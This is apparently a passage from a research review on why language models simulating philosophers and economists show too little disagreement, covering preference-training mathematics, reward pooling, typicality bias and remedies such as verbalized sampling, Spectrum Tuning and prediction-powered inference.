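Graham and colleagues describe a related problem in Hansen and colleagues' 2025 simulation of professional economic forecasters. The forecasters' survey answers are anonymous, so Hansen's team couldn't give the model each person's past forecasts. In most quarters, the simulated forecasts were visibly closer together than the real ones.

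### Settled and contested questions

Shi and Haupt suggested that models do best where a profession agrees. The data on economists test this most clearly, because Gürdal and Torul sorted their statements by how much the economists disagreed. The table shows how often two economists, or two models, gave the same answer.

| | Two economists | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Most settled third of statements | 46.5% | 79.6% |
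| Most contested third of statements | 31.2% | 61.0% |

Like the economists, the models agreed with one another less on contested statements than on settled ones. But even on contested statements, they agreed more than the economists did on settled ones.

The models' answers were also further from the most common answer when economists were divided. This seems to explain why the models did worse on statements from after 2019. Once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were, the decline over time shrank by about 74 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Even before that adjustment, the decline was weak, at less than a hundredth of a step per year on the five-point scale. Disagreement had a much clearer effect. When the standard deviation of the economists' answers was one step larger, the models were on average 0.43 steps further from the most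 common answer.

These results don't show that the models know less about contested questions. Suppose 36 economists agree with a statement, 34 are uncertain and 30 disagree. The most common answer is "agree", so a model that answers "uncertain" counts as wrong, even though a third of the panel gave the same answer. Most of the economists would count as wrong too. A better test would be whether a model can reproduce the 36–34–30 split, but that can't be measured from one answer per model.

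Settled questions may also be easier for models because the training data covers them. The economists' answers are public, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose by about 0.2 steps on statements published after its training data ended. Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear change. Both models are old, and two are too few to show how common the problem is.

The evidence on simulated individuals is harder to interpret. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, the edited model matched experts' scores for technical validity, market size and specificity about a third of the time. It matched only 10 percent of scores for competitive advantage, 6 percent for whether a product met a real need, and 4 percent for innovativeness. The researchers say the harder criteria depend more on values and outside knowledge, but market size also requires outside knowledge and was one of the easier criteria. Even on a ten-point scale,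 random guessing would match more than 4 percent of scores, so the model was probably wrong in a consistent direction, for example by scoring nearly every proposal too high for innovativeness. A simple correction might fix some of these errors.

The evidence from simulated populations is only suggestive. In Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's study, the simulated physicists' average was within 0.3 points of the real one on whether electrons exist, which few physicists would dispute, but off by 24.6 points on whether general relativity is just a tool for prediction. These were the best and worst of 30 results, and they didn't test whether errors grew with disagreement.

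A model's own view would be less misleading if the model signalled when experts were divided. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models in Gürdal and Torul's study reported an average confidence of 7.5, compared with 5.8 for the economists. When the economists disagreed more, with the standard deviation of their answers one step larger, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points and Grok 4.1's by only 0.7.

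## Why do models produce too little disagreement?

A model that gives each simulated expert the most likely answer for her profile understates disagreement, even if it accurately estimates how opinion in the profession is divided. Preference training pushes models toward answering this way. The text they are trained on may also misrepresent the profession.

### Answering with the most likely view

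The law of total variance splits the disagreement in a population into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | G)] + Var(E[X | G])

X is a person's answer and G is her group, such as her specialty. The first term is the average disagreement within groups. The second measures how far apart the groups' averages are.

Two invented examples show what happens to each part when a model always gives the more likely answer. In both, a profession has two specialties of equal size, and everyone either accepts a claim (1) or rejects it (0). In the first example, 60 percent of one specialty and 70 percent of the other accept the claim. In the second, the shares are 60 and 40 percent.

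| | Variance within specialties | Variance between specialties | Total variance | Correlation of specialty and view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70%, real experts | 0.225 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.1 |
| 60% and 70%, simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 60% and 40%, real experts | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 60% and 40%, simulated | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the first example, most people in both specialties accept the claim, so every simulated expert accepts it and the simulation leaves out the 35 percent who reject it. In the second, everyone in one specialty accepts the claim and everyone in the other rejects it. The total variance is still correct, so a developer who checked only that number would find nothing wrong.

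The same mechanism would therefore produce both of the main failures among the silicon philosophers. If groups share a majority view, every persona gives the same answer, and if they don't, specialty predicts views far too well. Most professional attributes are only weakly related to a philosopher's views, so groups will usually share a majority view and unanimity should be more common. This also fits the finding that the models exaggerated the strongest links between attributes and views but not the typical link.

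The law also explains why more information about each person helps. If G is a person's record of earlier answers instead of her specialty, more of the disagreement lies between groups, where the model can preserve it. Consistent with this, the simulated chief financial officers kept most of the real spread only when the prompt included their earlier ratings.

### What the most likely answer leaves unexplained

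This mechanism can enlarge a difference between groups but can't create one, because a model gives the same answer for two specialties that divide in the same way. Yet four models linked philosophy of biology to the biological view of personal identity, a link that Shi and Haupt report as non-significant in the full survey. Those models' estimates of the specialists' views were probably wrong before the models selected an answer.

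Middle answers are also hard to explain as the most likely answers. Mistral gave agnostic answers more than half of the time, but agnosticism would be the most likely answer only if philosophers were far less decided than they are. A model that gave each persona its group's average view would behave more like Mistral. In the second example above, it would answer 0.6 for one specialty and 0.4 for the other, and the variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.01.

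Finally, drawing answers at random should restore the missing disagreement if the model's probabilities are accurate, but often it doesn't. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examined the scores that models assign to each option before choosing one. On some prompts that called for an even choice, the favoured option's score was more than 14 units ahead, giving it odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap but still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

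### How preference training concentrates answers

Learning to predict text doesn't push a model toward unanimity. Suppose 60 percent of the relevant texts accept a claim, and the model expects acceptance with probability q. Its average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.6. Raising q to 0.98 would make the model do slightly better on the 60 percent and much worse on the other 40 percent.

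Maximising a reward works differently. If acceptance scores even slightly higher than rejection, a model gets the highest average reward by always accepting. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the source of the pressure toward a single answer. Developers usually counteract it with a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

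average reward − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used to derive the training method that Shi and Haupt applied to Llama:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), so a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

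Suppose the original model accepts a claim 60 percent of the time, acceptance has a reward 0.2 higher than rejection, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 to about 11 and changes the 60–40 split to 92–8. If rejection had the reward that was 0.2 higher, the split would become 83–17 in favour of rejection, so training doesn't always favour the view that was originally more common. If acceptance had the higher reward but β were 1, the split would barely change, from 60–40 to 65–35.

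On the scale that reward models normally use, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer in only about 55 percent of comparisons. Training on the preferences of almost evenly divided raters can therefore produce a model that nearly always gives the slightly more popular answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. Those answers do keep some probability, but it can be too small to help much. Halving β to 0.05 in the example would leave the minority with about 1 percent. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common settings, including a weak penalty, make a concentrated set of answers the goal of training. Under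 those settings, a model can lose variety even when training works as designed.

The formula describes training that reaches its optimum, which real training may not do. Raters mostly compare chatbot responses, not answers to the PhilPapers questions, so we don't know how large the reward gap is between "permissible" and "impermissible" when a model plays an ethicist. We have to test actual models to find out whether preference training narrows their answers.

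The results mostly suggest that preference training reduces variety, but there are exceptions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, preserved variety, while DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. After preference training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA got answers that all had essentially the same meaning. Some of that agreement is desirable because TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites other research in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning. It also reports that models can be more varied than the data they are meant to match.

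In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review earlier work and find that researchers most consistently blame the lack of disagreement on the stages of training that follow text prediction. They add that some narrowing of the range of answers is intended, since those stages are meant to make answers less toxic and more accurate.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across repeated queries than people within any country vary from one another. The researchers attribute this to alignment practices that make models stable and controllable. But comparing finished models with people can't show which stage of training is responsible, and querying one model repeatedly isn't the same as querying a panel of personas. The differences between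 models are more informative, because they show that current methods don't impose one fixed level of variety. On the study's measure of dispersion, GPT-4.1 scored 0.080 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.480.

### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many raters' comparisons without data on who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

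Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer answer A and the other 40 always prefer B. In a second group, all 100 raters find the two answers nearly equal, and each picks A 60 percent of the time. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons in both groups, so its score is higher than B's by the same amount. The scores therefore don't show whether a group is divided or undecided, and training treats both groups the same way.

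Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. This can favour a compromise that few people would choose first. Here is an invented panel of 100 raters who rank three positions on food:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
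|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Eating meat is fine | Animal products but no meat | Neither |
| 30 | Animal products but no meat | Neither | Eating meat is fine |
| 25 | Neither | Animal products but no meat | Eating meat is fine |

"Animal products but no meat" wins 55 percent of comparisons with eating meat and 75 percent with "neither", averaging 65 percent. Eating meat averages 45 percent and "neither" averages 40. The middle position gets the highest score even though it has only 30 first choices. This may be one reason trained models so often give moderate answers, though nobody has shown that it explains the results for philosophers or economists.

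Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that including this information makes an answer 1 point worse for each of 80 students and 10 points better for each of the other 20. Students gain 1.2 points on average, but answers with the information lose 80 percent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

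Some of the disagreement can still be detected in pooled data. The researchers used a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models to give each response a range of scores instead of a single one, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The conflict was detectable from the drop even though the reward model had no information about which instruction the raters had followed. A dispute between schools of ethics could be harder to detect than this conflict between two instructions.

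### Raters prefer typical text

Raters can narrow a model's answers even when they agree with one another. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It links this bias to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and find statements more believable when they are easy to process.

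To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset called HelpSteer. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then measured how probable each response was according to a model trained only to predict text. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The researchers express this by splitting the reward into two parts:

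r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one text-prediction model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for preference training gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the bias favours whichever was already most common. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a 60–40 split between two equally good answers becomes 94–6. The real effect could be much larger or smaller, because α was estimated from the average probability per token of whole responses, and developers use different values of β.

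Some of what *Verbalized Sampling* measures as bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity, since equally correct responses can differ in clarity and clear writing is probably more predictable than muddled writing. The test also measured a preference for typical text rather than typical opinions, so a conventional, well-written defence of an unusual position could still get a high rating. The bias is most likely to affect disagreement among philosophers where an unusual position also requires unusual wording.

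### Outsiders and famous authors

What a model learns about a group depends on who wrote about that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that people rarely state their identity when they write online. When a text names a group, an outsider may well have written it. A persona prompt that names the group may therefore bring out what other people say about its members.

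Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 demographic identities and four models from 2023. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' responses resembled more, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models. When the question was about what life is like for the group, the models' responses as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. GPT-4's response to a question about immigration, given as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

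The effect depended on the question. For a White person, it appeared in only 15 of 48 comparisons on political questions, and the researchers didn't find it when the task was to judge whether messages were toxic. Their best evidence that the group label causes the problem is that replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group usually moved the responses closer to what group members had written. The change helped less for White men and women.

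All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially uniform. Their 100 responses to a question typically covered only three of five categories. The models weren't simply choosing the most probable word every time, because the researchers had used a temperature of 1. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its text became incoherent and its opinions still varied less than people's.

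Wang and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the loss function in text prediction, which they say rewards the more likely output. That explanation is doubtful, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. They also suspect that alignment training made the two GPT models' answers more uniform, which is more consistent with the formula for preference training. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, another model in the study, was trained on data without moralising responses, and its answers still varied less than people's. Preference training therefore may not fully explain the uniformity, although a model can also pick up narrow habits by imitating other chatbots.

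The study covered demographic groups, and experts may differ from them. Philosophers publish under their own names, often with their specialty and university listed, so a model has more chances to connect a view with the kind of person who holds it. But they mostly publish on their own specialties, so a philosopher of biology's views on capital punishment may never have been published.

Published text also gives more weight to some experts than others. Gürdal and Torul found that 13 of their 15 models agreed with Nobel laureates more often than with other economists, by between 0.7 and 3.0 percentage points. They infer that the training data gives too much weight to the profession's most prominent members. The effect is small, and it could also mean that laureates more often hold the mainstream view.

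Even so, unequal publishing could matter a great deal on a closely divided question. Suppose 20 famous philosophers write half of the text about a claim and 180 others write the rest. If 80 percent of the famous philosophers and 40 percent of the others accept the claim, then 44 percent of all the philosophers accept it, but 60 percent of the text comes from those who do. A model that learned these proportions perfectly and always gave the more likely answer would predict that every philosopher accepts a claim that most of them reject.

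### Which causes are built in?

When a researcher asks a model for one best guess per profile, people with the same profile all get the same answer, so any disagreement among them is lost, however good the model is. The researcher can ask for random draws instead, but these would often assign views to the wrong people.

Maximising a reward inherently pushes a model toward a single answer, but developers choose how strong that push is. They set β, what raters compare, and when training stops. The large differences between models suggest that these choices matter.

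Pooling is mostly a practice that developers could change. They could record who made each comparison, or at least estimate how much raters disagree. But as long as they collect only comparisons, they won't learn how strongly each rater feels. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove typicality bias, because the bias is in the raters' judgments. Developers could try to measure it, though, and subtract it from the reward.

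Wang and colleagues expect newer models to misrepresent groups as long as developers train them on the same kind of online text. They do not make this claim about data that links texts to their authors' identities. Such data would be hard to collect for many groups, but much of it already exists for philosophers and economists, in signed publications, public profiles and the published answers of the Clark Center's panel.

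## Can prompting, training or statistical correction restore the disagreement?

Developers can restore some of the disagreement. Several methods bring the percentages for each answer to a single question closer to the real ones, but there is much less evidence that they recover which experts hold which views. Some methods need no human answers, while others need thousands, or answers from a random sample of the experts.

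### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models in open-ended conversation with one another. When the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 grew about 36-fold. But its conversations moved less far in meaning from where they had begun (0.02 on a measure of distance, down from 0.15), and separate conversations became more alike. This result is only suggestive for surveys, because the models were conversing freely. In a survey test described below, chat models at a temperature of 1.5 still gave answers that were far too uniform.

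Randomness can also add the wrong kind of variety. Suppose simulated philosophers' answers have half the variance of real ones. Adding independent noise to every answer can double the variance to match, but it also halves every correlation between questions. Since persona prompts tend to make correlations too strong, the weaker ones might even look more realistic. The simulation would then show the right amount of disagreement, but chance would have determined much of who disagreed with whom.

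Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, and only one, training a model to produce diverse output, reliably made separate conversations differ more from one another. But in the transcripts, the model had fallen into repetitive, often nonsensical text, with different nonsense in each conversation.

### Asking for percentages

A developer can ask a model how a group would divide, instead of having it answer as one person many times. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 59 Pew questions about economics. It tested three base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the three chat models built from them. The table shows the average percentage of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

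| | Simulating people | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, chat | 45.8 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 27.4 | 22.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B, chat | 42.7 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 14.2 |

Assuming that all four answers to every question were equally common would give an error of 27.1. All three chat models did worse than that when they simulated people. Two of them did better when they stated percentages, and Opus roughly halved the error. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that stated percentages were generally more accurate. The main exceptions were models trained on data about human behaviour, such as Centaur, which ranked second at simulating people and last at stating percentages.

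Base models were better than chat models at simulating people, though on this measure they barely beat the equal split. They shrank the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70 percent of their real size, while the chat models roughly doubled them. A developer who needs individual simulated respondents might therefore prefer a base model. But companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so nobody outside those companies can check whether these versions have the same advantage.

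Verbalized sampling applies the same idea to any kind of response by asking the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for typical text, proposed it as a way around that preference. When asked for one joke about coffee, a model is most likely to give a stereotypical one, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it is most likely to give several.

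In a test on poems, a base model scored 45.4 percent for diversity of meaning. After preference training, it scored 10.8 percent with ordinary prompts and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling. In simulations of people giving to charity, the method also brought the amounts closer to what real participants had donated. However, asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did no better than simply asking for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the correct answers when asked for all of them, and 78 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

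A bigger problem for anyone studying experts is that the model may recover the distribution of views in its training text rather than the distribution among experts. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. The method worked by that standard, but for philosophical views, matching the text would still give too much weight to philosophers who publish a lot.

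A model's stated percentages can also differ from the probabilities it assigns to the options when it answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the two differ even on which answer is most common. The developer has to choose between them, and needs some human answers to compare them with. Questions from the PhilPapers Survey are a poor test, since a model may have been trained on the published results.

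Finally, percentages for separate questions don't show which views people hold together. A developer could ask for the percentage of philosophers who hold each combination of views, but ten questions with five answers each have almost 10 million combinations. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) instead asks each persona for percentages and averages them. This can preserve disagreement among people with the same profile, but it doesn't produce a complete set of answers from any one simulated expert.

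### Combining different models

The economists' data give little reason to hope that several models, each leaning toward one answer, would together cover the range of experts' answers. Models from different companies agreed with each other nearly as often as models from the same company. When Kong and colleagues mixed model families within a conversation, the variety of meaning did not reliably increase.

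Even when a mixture of models contains disagreement, the proportions may be meaningless. If four of five models always say that eating meat is wrong and the fifth always says it is fine, the split is 80–20. Adding another model like the fifth changes it to 67–33, even though philosophers' views have not changed. To make the proportions meaningful, the developer would have to weight the models using human answers.

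Letting simulated experts talk to one another can reduce the variety of their answers. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of personas write research proposals on 20 topics and estimated how many distinct ideas the proposals contained. The estimate was 8.1 for groups of early-career researchers and 4.7 for groups of experts from different fields. Expertise alone doesn't explain the gap, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when everyone spoke as equals. Increasing the group from three personas to seven raised the estimate only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Research proposals aren't opinions, but it is safer to keep the respondents in a silicon sample from seeing one another's answers.

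Differences in training data may matter more than the number of models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then repeatedly retrained the models on their pooled output. A single model predicted real text best at the start, but it got worse quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. The main experiment used tiny models and didn't involve opinions, but it suggests why commercial models, which learn from much of the same text, would add little variety to one another.

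### Describing each person in more detail

Building personas from richer data requires collecting that data first, and the results so far are inconsistent. Simulations based on long interviews did well on Park and colleagues' measure, but Pew's detailed profiles still produced large errors.

The measured benefit of a detailed persona depends heavily on how researchers test it. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the World Values Survey answers of 480 people in 12 countries. Its "experts" are 14 prompts, one for each topic, such as religion or migration, that have a model summarise a person's answers from a sociologist's viewpoint. When a model filled in the same questionnaire using these summaries, it matched the person's general position on 90.8 percent of the questions. But this mostly tests whether the summaries preserved answers the model had already received. In a harder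 test, the researchers withheld a whole topic and had the model infer the person's views on it from the rest. The model was 5.3 percent more accurate with the summaries than with a plain list of the person's other answers.

The problem is harder for a developer with a new question. A philosopher's answers about free will and consciousness may help a model predict her view of AI welfare, but only to the extent that views on these topics are correlated.

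### Training on the whole range of answers

Preference training narrowed Llama's answers in Shi and Haupt's experiment, even though the training data came from philosophers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys and draws from random distributions. Each training example describes a task and then lists answers in random order. The model learns to predict the answers and, as in ordinary text prediction, does best when its probabilities match how common each answer is.

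They trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets not used in training. Here are the results for Google's Gemma on one of these datasets, a collection of international opinion questions. Lower numbers mean a closer match with people's answers.

| | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 0.270 |
| Base model | 0.094 |
| Base model after Spectrum Tuning | 0.077 |

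Most of the improvement over the chat version comes from using the base model. Across all three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, did worse in one and made no clear difference in the other 10. The method worked about as well on average when Sorensen and colleagues started from the chat versions, so ordinary chat training doesn't seem to destroy the information permanently. But models trained this way are generally worse than chat versions at other tasks.

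After Spectrum Tuning, Gemma was much better than the chat version at predicting how a population divides, but only slightly better at predicting how an individual will answer. In one test, the models predicted a person's World Values Survey answers after seeing some of the person's other answers. The tuned model was right 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for the base model and 40.4 percent for the chat version. Recovering combinations of views may require training on complete sets of answers, as in Huang, Li and Shao's experiment with teachers.

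Training on distributions also doesn't always carry over to new questions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that trains models on how 22 groups of Americans answered 3,229 survey questions. On a new question about the Supreme Court, the models' average answer was off by 33 percent, or more than one step on a four-point scale.

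### Correcting the total with a real sample

A developer can measure any bias in a model's answers by asking some real experts the same question. Prediction-powered inference takes the model's average answer over a large group and adds the average gap between human and model answers among the people who were asked. Its basic logic comes from survey statisticians, who have long combined samples with predictions from other data.

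Suppose a developer asks 40 randomly chosen experts whether they accept a claim and uses a model to predict the answers of 300 others. The model predicts that 60 percent of the 300 accept it. It also predicts that 26 of the 40 accept it (65 percent), but only 22 do (55 percent). The model's prediction is therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50 percent. The 40 experts' answers alone would have given 55 percent. The correction removes the model's bias and uses its predictions to adjust for these 40 being slightly more inclined to accept the claim than the rest.

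The standard error shows how far such an estimate typically is from the truth. If opinion is evenly split, each answer has a variance of 0.25, so asking 40 people gives a standard error of √(0.25/40), or about 0.079. The corrected estimate has a variance of

Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n

where y is a human answer, ŷ is the model's answer for the same person, N is 300 and n is 40. If the model's answers are also evenly split and have a correlation of ρ with the experts' answers, Var(y − ŷ) is 0.5(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.8, this is 0.1, and the standard error falls to about 0.058. When ρ is 0.4, it is 0.3, which is more than the variance of the human answers themselves. The standard error then rises to about 0.091, so the developer would have been better off without the model. In this example, the simple correction helps only if ρ is above about 0.57.

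A tuned weight avoids the loss. The developer multiplies every model answer by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (model's average over the 300) + average over the 40 of (y − λŷ)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. The best value in this example is ρ × 300/340, or about 0.71 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.35 when ρ is 0.4. The table also shows how many experts the developer would need to ask to get the same precision without a model.

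| | Standard error | Equivalent number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 experts alone | 0.079 | 40 |
| ρ = 0.8, simple correction | 0.058 | 75 |
| ρ = 0.8, tuned weight | 0.052 | 92 |
| ρ = 0.4, simple correction | 0.091 | 30 |
| ρ = 0.4, tuned weight | 0.073 | 47 |

These figures assume that the developer knows the best weight. In practice she has to estimate it from the same 40 experts, so the weight she uses is less exact.

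Heterogeneity collapse makes the method useless, though not harmful. If a model gives every expert the same answer, the correction subtracts exactly what the model's average added, leaving only the average of the 40 real answers. To improve on that average, the model has to predict which experts are more likely to accept the claim, and models simulating philosophers have done this poorly.

### How much the correction has gained

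Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on three survey questions, with 100 human answers for each and four small models. Without a correction, the averages were off by 35 to 86 percent, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. A correction with a tuned weight reduced the error to between 3 and 5 percent. Most of that improvement came from the 100 human answers, whose average would have been unbiased without any model. Adding the models was equivalent to asking 1 to 7 more people, or 14 in the best case. The simple correction was harmful, making the 100 answers only as useful as about 57 to 68 would have been alone.

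*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) found similar gains for 83 questions from two large American surveys. When the aim was to estimate an average, conventional statistical predictors trained on people's survey answers improved precision as much as adding 7 to 12 percent more respondents would. Language models helped less. For a sample of 40 experts, even the conventional predictors would help only as much as adding three to five more people.

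When human answers are limited, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for statistical correction rather than to train the model. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any. It makes sense to ask more people the questions on which the model's errors are likely to vary most.

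### What the correction leaves out

The correction applies only to the quantity the developer chose. Correcting the support for each of two claims to 50 percent doesn't show whether the same experts accept both. She can also correct the number who accept both, by counting them among the 40 experts and comparing that count with the model's. But she has to do this for every combination she cares about. Wei and Zhu also found generally smaller gains for relationships between variables than for averages.

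Statistical correction doesn't change the simulated experts. If the developer asks one of them a follow-up question, or why she rejects the claim, the same uncorrected model answers. Rare views are also easy to miss, because a sample of 40 real experts will often include nobody who holds them. If the model never produces such a view either, the corrected estimate of how many experts hold it is zero.

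The method also depends on the 40 being a random sample. If experts with firm opinions are more likely to reply, the gap between human and model answers may be different for those who reply than for those who don't. A model can't correct for this, and the low response to the PhilPapers Survey suggests that it is a real risk.

Many groups of experts are small enough to ask directly. The survey results imply that specialists in philosophy of religion make up about 3 percent of the profession, which would be about 230 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, simulating 300 experts helped about as much as asking seven more real ones, who could also have explained their answers.

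## Does alignment need expert disagreement, and would a perfect imitation supply it?

Making a simulated panel disagree as much as a real one is worthwhile only if alignment needs that disagreement. Some people think it doesn't, because a system has to act one way in the end. Others think alignment does need disagreement, but that no imitation could supply it, even one that predicted every expert's answer correctly.

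### The case for settling for an aggregate

A care robot that sees an elderly man fall must either tell his family or keep quiet, even if ethicists disagree about his privacy. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) starts from this need for a single decision. Its agent gives weights to several moral theories and then has to find one compromise policy. The weights might come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders.

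*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a common approach to alignment. Researchers ask people about simulated dilemmas, infer from the answers how each person scores outcomes, and combine the scores into one function for the system to maximise. The combined function preserves none of the disagreement between people. If a developer can get the right function some other way, she seems to have no use for their separate opinions.

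Defenders of an aggregate can add that experts have no special authority on values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgments. In one dilemma, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, which kills one person and saves five. In another, he pushes a heavy person into its path, which also kills one and saves five. Professional philosophers rated the two acts the same 54 percent of the time if they read about the diversion first, and 73 percent if they read about the push first. The figures were 53 and 68 percent for non-academics, and 50 and 75 percent for philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

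In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but the extra thought didn't make the effects any smaller.

A later study by Horvath and Wiegmann had slightly more favorable results for philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested five ways of framing a moral scenario, such as describing an act as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman. Only one of the five had a significant effect on moral philosophers, compared with two for laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers have a real advantage in the swimmer case. But an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ, and across all five scenarios the effect sizes did not differ significantly between the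 groups.

Kauppinen disputes the sceptical conclusion in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defending both the standard methods of ethics and the idea that ethicists are skilled at using thought experiments.

These experiments are a good reason to distrust an ethicist's snap verdict on a case, but a weaker reason to ignore her arguments, which other people can check. They also give no reason to prefer an average of experts to the individual experts. If everyone on a panel reads the cases in the same order, that order biases them all in the same direction, and averaging their answers doesn't remove the bias.

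### Disagreement as evidence

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that suppressing relevant disagreement makes AI systems less accurate, quite apart from whether it is unfair to anyone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and methods to a task, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also prepare better and share more information when they expect others to see things differently.
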